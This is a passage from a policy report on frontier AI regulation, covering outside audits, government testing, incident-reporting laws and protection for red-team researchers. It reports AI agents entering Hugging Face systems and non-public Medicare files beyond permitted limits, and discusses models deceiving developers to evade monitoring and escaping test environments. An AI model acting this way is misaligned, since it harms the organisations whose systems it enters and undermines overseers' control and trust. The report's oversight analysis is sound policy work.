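The best practical argument for the Californian approach is that legislatures will pass it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed. CSIS compared nine bills, codes and voluntary frameworks and found that all of them call on developers to write a framework, publish it, and assess and mitigate risks, so a legislator starting today would not have to invent much.

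SB 53's approach also stays useful as models improve, because it does not depend on a test that they could outgrow. The law requires each company to review its framework at least once a year and explain how it takes new standards into account. The same wording covers the biologists' finding whether they used a quiz or a method invented after 2025.

Another reason, given by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, is that the methods and evidence companies disclose can inform a better law later. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, and another the state agency that receives companies' filings. Their account is sympathetic to the law, but they accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and that much depends on how detailed the state expects frameworks to be.

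One objection to holding developers to their own promises is that weak promises are easier to keep. Two developers might both find that an expert can defeat their model's pathogen safeguards within a week. One has promised to withhold any model that fails this way, while the other has promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations". If both release their models, only the first has broken the law. A sensible lawyer would advise that company to promise less next year.

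A developer can also change its framework, but it has to publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could raise its biology threshold, launch a model the next day and publish the change weeks later. The state would have a decent case that the company was still bound by the version on its website, but the statute doesn't clearly say so.

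Supporters can reply that publication discourages this. Journalists, customers and rival companies can compare frameworks, and a legislator can ask in public why one developer's threshold is higher than another's. This is plausible but depends on companies disclosing enough to compare.

So far, disclosure is uneven. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the European Code with the published policies of eight developers. It had frameworks to compare for five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute's companion comparison of testing methods includes details such as whether a developer relaxed the limits on how much text a model could process in cyber tests, or counted a biology task as solved if the model managed it once in five tries. A legislator would need such details to know whether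 one company's "low risk" means the same as another's.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, has a broader scope that includes training data and computing power. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to the researchers changing the questions and adding companies. Still, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers were steadily becoming more open by choice.

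Both studies came out before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they describe voluntary disclosure and can't show whether the law has helped. Repeating their comparisons on system cards from 2026 would be a cheap way to find out, and California should consider funding it.

On balance, requiring companies to publish a framework is a reasonable first law, but legislatures should add to it. The most useful addition would probably be the clause on test records that New York dropped. The clause named no particular test, so it would not go out of date, and it required companies to keep the details rather than publish them, so it would not have spread instructions for making a pathogen. It would also have made vague promises somewhat less useful to companies. They could still have set easy thresholds, but they would have had to keep records precise enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

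## Independent audits and government testing

Records of a developer's tests are of little use if nobody outside the company can check them. California and New York let developers decide whether to allow outside checks. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and the EU's Code of Practice already calls for outside testers. Government institutes in London and Washington test models under agreements with developers.

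A developer has some reason to test its models honestly, because it would suffer if one of them helped cause a disaster. But it also judges the results and earns money from the launch. Even a careful developer misses things. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An outsider can also run the same test on several companies' models, as AISI does with its hacking tasks, which gives legislators a comparison they could not get from separate system cards.

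Outside testers have weaknesses too. They usually know the model less well than its builders do and get less time with it. They may also lack the internal access they need, as METR warned after testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What an auditor does

The developer or a regulator first appoints an auditor and decides what the audit will cover. The auditor then gets access to documents, and sometimes to staff, computer systems and the model itself. After examining or testing these, the auditor writes a report, and the developer corrects any problems the auditor found. Ideally, the auditor then checks that the corrections worked.

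The word "audit" can refer to either a compliance audit or a fresh test of the model. A compliance audit compares what a company did with what the law or its own safety framework required. Take the developer whose biologists found that a new model could help produce a pathogen, and whose safeguards failed against one tester. A compliance auditor would check whether the company ran the biology tests its framework promised, kept a record of the tester who got through, and followed its own procedure in approving the launch. The auditor might never use the model. In a fresh test, outside biologists would try to get past the safeguards themselves.

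A company could pass a compliance audit and still fail a new test of its model. If its framework only promised to "consider" stronger safeguards, holding a meeting about them might be enough to comply. A compliance audit is easier to write into law, though, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with a document and does not need an agreed standard for how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

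### Illinois: an annual audit of compliance

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must be audited starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also starts on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors may have only a few months of conduct under the framework to examine.

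Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks. That section also covers transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore ask whether the developer misled the public by leaving the successful tester out of its published summary.

The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety.

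The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or using the model, and a developer could argue that "materials" means only documents.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

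Officials who ask to see the report are also entitled only to a redacted version. This is odd, because the Act exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that officials were expected to have them. The legislature should give officials the full report, since they are most likely to need the details that a company has good reason to hide from the public.

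The Act is weakest at getting problems fixed. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the developer does not have to adopt them or explain why it has not. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. However, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, and a signed audit report listing the deviations would make that case much easier to bring.

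A frontier model capability that doubles every four months would grow eightfold between annual audits. Compliance audit findings would go out of date more slowly than model test results, because a company's procedures change more slowly than its models, but a clean report from January would still be weak evidence about a model released in November.

### California: rules for auditors before rules for audits

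California legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53 in 2025. A year later they passed two bills on auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Both became law on September 9, 2026.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these organisations "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model does more than the law requires.

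A developer might voluntarily hire an auditor to help its legal defence. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an auditor followed one of the standards identified under SB 813 is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. A cautious lawyer might still advise against an audit, because the other side could presumably ask to see an unflattering report.

The second law creates a public registry of auditors. Starting January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry.

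AB 1405 also sets rules on independence, but legislators weakened at least one of them. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

The agency estimated that the registry would also cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the July 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees should cover some of this.

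Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards later audit requirements. Deciding who may perform audits before requiring them could prevent bad ones. But Illinois developers will need auditors in January 2028, when California's criteria for its super-auditors are only just due and its registry is still up to a year away.

### The European Code: outside tests with two exceptions

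The EU AI Act does not require third-party evaluation, which CSIS describes as controversial in Europe too. The Commission's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to run their own tests and also to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, a fresh test that Illinois does not require.

A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as another model that has already been through the Code's process. The company can also skip it after searching early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failing to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risk is acceptable.

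Both exceptions are sensible, but a developer could apply either too broadly. The developer makes the first judgement about whether its new model is as safe as the old one, which the outside test was partly meant to establish. A company that offers evaluators little money or access may also find that few apply. The AI Office would have to examine the search, including what the company offered, to tell whether evaluators were scarce or were put off by the terms.

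### The FRONTIER Act: two kinds of outside check

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a compliance audit and a judgement on whether the developer's precautions are good enough.

The federal compliance audit would be annual and would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, but the federal auditor would have access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records. However, the federal auditor would check only whether the company followed its framework, while the Illinois auditor also covers transparency reports and misleading statements. Under floor preemption, these differences would make it hard to say which audit is stricter.

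Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate over a draft officials had not seen. It would have to disclose any limits on its access in the report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, according to Rep. Lori Trahan.

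A new under secretary would license these organisations. Each applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will keep its tests up to date. The under secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This is an unusually direct answer to the pacing problem because the tests would have to be updated without legislators having to amend the statute.

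An organisation would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives evaluators a strong reason to look for flaws, but it might also encourage them to protect their licences by listing every conceivable weakness, and officials could easily miss the serious ones.

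The hardest part of the job would be applying the bill's standard, under which risk mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the pathogen case, an evaluator would have to estimate the chance of a deadly attack and compare it with the value of benefits such as faster drug research. Red-team results can't settle that comparison, and two competent organisations could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

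These assessments could also take about 18 months from enactment to start. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable organisation got its licence. Any delay between those steps would add to the total.

The June 2026 draft was simpler and broader. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director would have licensed the organisations, and every large frontier developer would have had to hire one.

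### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own AI safety bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, under the bill independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate both the company and its models. They would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

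Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Registration sounds like a lower bar than a licence, although that would depend largely on what the department could demand before accepting a registration. Under the reported deadline, an evaluator who discovered something alarming in the second week of a two-month assessment might not have to report it until the assessment was over. Congress could fix this by starting the 72 hours when the evaluator identifies the risk.

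The table compares the schemes that would put an outsider inside a developer.

| Scheme | What the outsider examines | Government approval of the outsider | Frequency | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the state's rules on frameworks and disclosure | None | Yearly | Law; audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | The model | None in advance | As part of a model's risk assessment | In use by companies that sign |
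| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Compliance with the company's framework | None | Yearly | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Whether the precautions are adequate | Licence | At least every six months | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft | The company and its models | Registration | Periodic | Not introduced when reported |

### Who pays and who chooses

The Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit rules and Anthropic's draft would all have developers pay their auditors. All three forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit rules also bar developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other.

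These rules stop a developer from buying a particular result, but an auditor still has reason to please a client who can hire another auditor next year. That incentive is stronger here than in most markets because there are so few frontier developers that losing one could cost an auditor much of its income. Illinois does not limit how many years a company may keep the same auditor.

Public companies in the United States pay their own financial auditors too, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner in charge to rotate off after five years and created a separate board to inspect audit firms. A state could adopt both measures for AI audits. It could also collect the audit fees from developers and appoint the auditors itself. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and it could collect audit fees the same way. State appointment would remove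 most of the commercial pressure on auditors, but only if the state had staff who could tell a good auditor from a bad one.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Several drafters were evidently unsure whether enough evaluators would be available. The EU Code excuses companies that cannot find one, and the FRONTIER Act's deadline for verification starts only when there is a licensed organisation "with capacity to accept an engagement".

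Auditors' skills may be a bigger problem than their number. Only a few companies are large enough to need an audit, so a dozen good teams might be plenty. But an accounting firm that knows how to check a company's internal controls may have nobody who can judge the quality of a biology test, and a safety laboratory that can design the test may never have audited anything. The FRONTIER Act would let a verification organisation hire specialist subcontractors and remain responsible for their work, which seems a practical way to combine these skills. Strict rules on independence would exclude some of the people who understand frontier models best, because they have often worked for the developers or hope to.

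The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. It warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of doubtful quality. The chamber is right about the lack of standards, at least for new tests of models. Its objection is much weaker for compliance audits, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without deciding what the ideal test would be.

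### AISI and CAISI

Government testers avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on developers for fees. They can also use secret information about weapons and hostile hackers that private auditors would not normally see.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown what a government testing body can do with its hacking simulations. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like AISI, CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. CSIS lists five developers that have signed, and Meta is not among them.

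The two institutes started with very different budgets. The UK government gave AISI's forerunner, a taskforce created in 2023, an initial £100 million. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's forerunner. Both bodies have changed since, so these figures indicate how seriously each government first took the job, not what it spends now. Skilled staff may cost more than computing time, because the experts who build networks such as Zero Energy could earn far more at the companies whose models they test.

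The UK and US governments have also changed their institutes' names and emphasis. CSIS notes that the UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" and the United States dropped the word, as part of a wider move away from the language of AI safety. Both institutes continued testing, but the changes show that ministers and presidents decide what these bodies look for.

### The June order and the September accord

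President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for companies to give the federal government access to models before release. Shortly before the November election, the details of the review process were still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell how long a test lasts or what happens if a model does badly.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so the public would have no legal remedy if a company chose an undemanding auditor or stopped the audits after a year. It may still be useful, because a company that hires a serious outside auditor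 to honour it will have done much of the preparation for Illinois's requirement.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

A bill introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to assess and monitor AI systems. Developers could not release an advanced model without taking part. In September 2026 the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They cited the recent hacking by groups of AI agents and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

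Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point AI safety framework on October 7. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that, under the framework, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models. Government and third-party testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards.

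A committee aide suggested that government experts would be well placed to test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. Dividing the work this way makes sense because the knowledge needed for weapons tests is often secret and much of the research on deceptive models happens outside government.

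The framework contains no legislative text and does not specify how it would be enforced. It has mattered more since the election, because the Democrats' new Senate majority puts Cantwell in line to chair the committee. She may find some common ground with the current Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, who has called for "independent judges" of AI safety but wants a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

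### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access is quick to arrange. CAISI signed agreements with three more developers within three months of the Mythos Preview announcement, while Congress has yet to pass any law on frontier AI. A company that trusts its tester may also share information that a law could not easily force it to disclose. OpenAI, for instance, gave METR examples of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour that the company could probably have withheld.

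The disadvantage is that either side can end the arrangement. A developer could give testers less time with a model it expects to do badly, or withdraw altogether. A president could end the scheme as easily as Trump ended Biden's reporting duty in January 2025. The testers know this, and may soften a report to get access to the next model. A developer that never signed gives them nothing.

Compulsory access would apply to every covered developer and would survive a change of president, but it would be slow to enact. If developers needed a government pass to release a model, a small agency with a queue of models would come under pressure to make its tests quick and easy. Companies might also doubt that the government would judge them fairly. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and a company in that position could reasonably fear a politically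 motivated verdict.

Congress could avoid much of this by separating the right to test a model from the power to block it. A statute could require the largest developers to give government testers access to their models for a fixed period before release, with and without safeguards. The company could still launch on schedule, regardless of what the testers found. The testers would choose their methods and update them without another vote. Congress would not have to define a dangerous model first, which is the slowest part of most AI bills to settle. CAISI's existing agreements could continue in the meantime, and Congress could learn from them how long a useful test takes.

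## Reporting incidents and dangerous capabilities

Auditors and government testers examine a model only at intervals. If it does something dangerous in between, officials usually have to hear about it from the developer.

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the access. The case is a good test of the reporting laws because it was plainly serious, but most of the American definitions of an incident depend on injury, and opening a file does not by itself injure anybody.

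### Capabilities, incidents and near misses

A law can require developers to report dangerous capabilities that their testers find, incidents that have done harm, or near misses, which are events that could have done serious harm but didn't. Reports of capabilities and near misses give the earliest warning, but the laws passed so far mostly cover incidents.

No state sets a deadline that runs from the day a developer discovers a capability. The public and other developers must wait for the transparency report, although a competitor's model may be only months from the same capability. If the company never releases the model, state officials rely on its confidential summaries. When those are quarterly, officials could learn of a result from the first week of the quarter only in the last. In Europe, the AI Office learns of the capability before the model is released.

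Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would shorten this wait to seven days. According to PYMNTS, the Commerce Department would have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. If the 48 hours start when the developer reports, Congress could learn of such an incident within nine days of its discovery. But it may be hard to say when a developer has "discovered" a capability. With a result as uncertain as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, a company could spend weeks deciding which figure to believe.

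State agencies hear about incidents within days, but the public may never see the individual reports. Information about near misses mostly stays inside the company. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are to consider near misses when they list a model's risks, which improves the list but doesn't alert anyone else.

### What counts as an incident

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four parts, and New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

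- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

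The first three parts apply only if harm occurs. On a plain reading of these laws, a developer would not have to report the theft of even the most dangerous model's weights until the theft caused harm. A developer that noticed a customer using its model to plan a biological attack would also not have to report it unless the attack caused harm.

Only the deception clause works as a duty to report near misses. It sensibly excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", since testers who try to provoke deception will often succeed. It would still cover a model that hid what it had done during an ordinary coding test. But the developer would have to report the episode only if it concluded that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and a company that had already fixed the problem could easily persuade itself that the risk had not.

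This definition is narrower than California's stated purpose. The legislature wrote in its findings that prompt reports will inform officials of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and an emerging risk is one that has not yet killed anyone.

Europe's definition is broader. According to CSIS, developers there must report events including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The FRONTIER Act seems closer to the state laws. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, says the July version covers stolen model weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk.

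| Measure | What developers must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it |
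| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
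| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | Critical safety incidents, under a federal definition | Commerce Department | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline | More incidents than in July | Not settled | Not settled |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 bill | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days from discovery |

All three state laws also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For ordinary incidents, the Illinois General Assembly's text sets a 72-hour deadline, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law does too, although CSIS lists 15 days for both Illinois and California.

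### When the clock starts

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the state's 72-hour reporting rule as markedly different from California's. The event that starts the reporting period may matter as much as the number of hours. California counts from "discovering" the incident but doesn't define the word, so a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating. Illinois closes that loophole by counting from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

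New York's reporting period starts when a company suspects an incident "or" when it confirms one. A company that suspected an incident on Monday and confirmed it two weeks later might claim that the later date applied. New York's office can write rules and should probably write one that makes the earlier date count.

A first report under any of these laws can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether the company was using the model internally. A developer can write that in an afternoon and correct it later, which weakens the best argument for California's 15-day deadline, that a developer may not understand an incident after three days. But amended reports are optional, so officials could receive one paragraph in the first week and nothing more. A compulsory second report giving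 the cause and the fix would be more useful than a shorter deadline for the first.

### The Medicare files under each law

Only California's law was in force when the agent opened the files, but it is still worth running the dates through all of them.

Each of these deadlines runs from when the company discovers the event, so none would have started on June 18. If OpenAI discovered the event on August 1, California's 15-day deadline would have been August 16, and a report on September 10 would have been 25 days late. If OpenAI discovered it on August 31, the deadline would have been September 15, and the same report would have been early. Under the 72-hour rules, the latest possible deadline was September 3, which OpenAI would have missed by at least a week. A seven-day deadline, as in Moran's bill, would have passed by September 7.

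These dates matter only if the event counted as a reportable incident, and in California it almost certainly didn't. The first part of the definition concerns a model's weights, but the agent opened a government's files. Reading files also falls far short of the 50 deaths or billion dollars in damage in the second part. OpenAI may well have lost control of the agent, but the third part also requires death or bodily injury. The remaining part concerns deception. OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice, which might mean the agent concealed what it had done, but poor monitoring would explain the delay just as well.

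The European Code comes closer. An agent that gets into a government's files could well have caused a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline that would have passed by September 5. If the files held patients' records, the agent might also have violated the patients' rights, which has a 15-day deadline. But people could disagree about what counts as "serious", and European officials might not expect a report about a portal in Australia.

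The event might qualify as loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, depending on whether the final definition requires an injury, as the state definitions do. Lau and colleagues say Trahan's November rewrite would expand incident reporting, and the Medicare case is a good test of the new wording. Moran's bill seems the most likely to cover the event because it includes security breaches, but the Commerce Department would set the thresholds after consulting developers.

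OpenAI's report on September 10 would not have satisfied the three state laws even if they had applied, because they require a developer to report to the state's own agency. None of them requires it to warn the organisation whose system its model entered. That warning was the most useful one for Medicare, whose staff could have closed the way in and checked which files the agent had opened. An emergency agency in California could have done little except pass the message on.

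### Serious events below the catastrophic threshold

In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) wrote in August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently acted outside their permitted limits, and that lawmakers had no settled way to deal with serious incidents in training or testing that pose no imminent risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face was one such incident. Singer and colleagues expect these incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and say California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about them.

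A law's reporting threshold is too high if developers don't have to report an agent that gets inside a government health portal. Drafters did have reasons for a high threshold. If developers had to report every time an agent tried to access something it shouldn't, a small state office might receive thousands of reports a week and overlook the one that mattered. A narrow definition also makes a bill easier to pass.

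Legislators could lower the reporting threshold without asking anyone to predict a catastrophe. They could require a report whenever a developer's model gets into another organisation's non-public systems or data without permission, whether the developer was training, testing or using the model at the time. An official or a judge could check computer logs to see whether this had happened. The duty would have covered both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, and legislators could require the developer to tell the affected organisation as well as the state. Large developers could include a count of failed attempts, with a few examples, in the summaries they already send every three months. Theft of model weights should be reportable on the same terms, even if nobody is injured.

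A rule like this is modelled on the incidents of one summer, and the next serious event may look quite different. A more general rule could, for example, require developers to report any safety problem that led them to stop a training run or withdraw a model. That would cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought to list, but it would also give companies a reason to hesitate before stopping a run. The narrower rule is safer, provided that officials can add to it.

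Every reporting deadline that starts at discovery also rewards a company for looking less carefully. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn what its agent had done, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that. The remedy is to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, as OpenAI itself proposed in August. Without that requirement, a developer that monitors well will file more reports than a careless competitor and look more dangerous.

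### Who sees the reports

California, Illinois and New York all exempt incident reports from public-records requests. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, according to the text of the section reproduced by Counsel Stack. The rules in Illinois are much the same. New York's new office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion.

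Officials don't have to show legislators any individual report. They must produce an annual summary with anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting on January 1, 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. An incident in Illinois in January 2027 might therefore not appear in a summary for two years.

Anonymity will also be hard to preserve with so few developers. If the California office describes an incident in any detail, people in the industry will guess whose model it was, but without those details legislators will learn little more than how many incidents occurred. The New York and Illinois summaries are more promising in one respect, because they must include any changes to the law that the officials recommend.

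A national law could replace some of this, since all three state laws already allow developers to report under an equivalent federal rule. The New York State Senate's text would still require developers to send the state a copy at the same time as the federal report. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

### Publishing without helping attackers

An attacker may exploit a weakness that a developer publishes before fixing it, but if the report stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the developer described the event honestly or whether officials acted on it. Drafters can address both problems with redaction, confidential filing or delayed publication, each of which suits a different kind of finding.

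Redaction works when only a small part of a document is dangerous. A developer can remove the exact wording that defeated a safeguard and still disclose that a tester bypassed it, how many attempts that took and whether the fix worked. But the developer decides what to remove, and California and New York don't require anyone to compare the published version with the full one. Auditors in Illinois will at least be entitled to see both.

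Confidential filing gives officials the details without giving them to attackers, and companies will probably be franker in a report that their competitors can't read. It suits the first days after an incident, when the facts are uncertain and the weakness may still be unfixed. Its usefulness depends almost entirely on the office that receives the reports. If the staff can't tell a serious finding from a trivial one, they may not act on a serious report, and nobody outside the office will know to ask about it.

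In software security, researchers who find a flaw often give the maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and the public eventually gets the facts. This approach would suit most jailbreaks and break-ins, but it suits dangerous capabilities much less well. A method for making a pathogen would be just as dangerous to publish after 90 days, and a developer cannot recall copies of a model whose weights it has released.

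None of the three state laws requires anyone to publish an individual incident report once the danger has passed, and the exemptions from public-records requests have no end date. Legislators could reasonably require a full confidential report within 72 hours and a public account after 90 days, with anything that would still help an attacker permanently redacted. A developer that wanted more time could ask the regulator, who would then decide on the delay instead of the company.

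### What data-breach laws achieved

CSIS notes that the 72-hour deadline is already sometimes used for data breaches and for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Data breach laws require organisations to notify people whose personal information has been lost or stolen. They are a good comparison because American states adopted them one at a time, which allowed researchers to measure their effects. California's law was the first and took effect in 2003.

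Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used Federal Trade Commission data on identity theft from 2002 to 2009. States adopted disclosure laws at different times, so the researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. They found that adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. The benefit was small, and it came from notices sent directly to people who could act on them, for instance by watching their bank accounts or freezing their credit.

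The most useful lesson for AI is about when a company must report. Breach laws generally require a report once someone has obtained the data, even if no victim has lost money, although some states excuse a company that finds little risk of harm. The frontier AI laws mostly require a report only after an injury. If breach laws worked the same way, a company that lost a million customers' records could stay silent until a thief used them.

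Other parts of breach laws carry over less well to AI. These laws usually put the main duty on the organisation that held the data, which is often the first to know. When an AI agent breaks in, its developer may be the first to know, or the only one able to find out, so the duty has to fall on the developer too. The 6.1% also can't serve as a forecast, because people who received breach notices could protect themselves, whereas the AI reports go to state agencies in confidence.

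No one will soon be able to repeat the study for frontier AI. Identity theft is common enough to count state by state, but serious incidents at frontier developers are rare, only three states have reporting laws, and a model released in one state is usually available in all the others. Legislators will have to judge these laws by simpler evidence, such as how many reports developers file, how soon after an incident they file them, and how often a serious incident that no developer reported becomes public.

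## Protection for outside researchers and employees who report flaws

Developers can only report the flaws they notice, and outside researchers and employees often notice others. Paid auditors and government testers have a developer's permission to look for flaws, but an academic with an ordinary account usually doesn't. An employee who reports a flaw may lose their job.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders found in released models. For example, some safeguards failed in less widely used languages, and customers could remove a model's safety training through the developer's service.

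### What outside researchers risk

In early 2024, the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of what a red team does, including attempts to get around safeguards, even if the user only wanted to report the weakness. A company could close a user's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly and without warning suspended an artist who was investigating whether pictures from its image generator plagiarised existing work. Suspensions without refunds quickly cost users hundreds of dollars.

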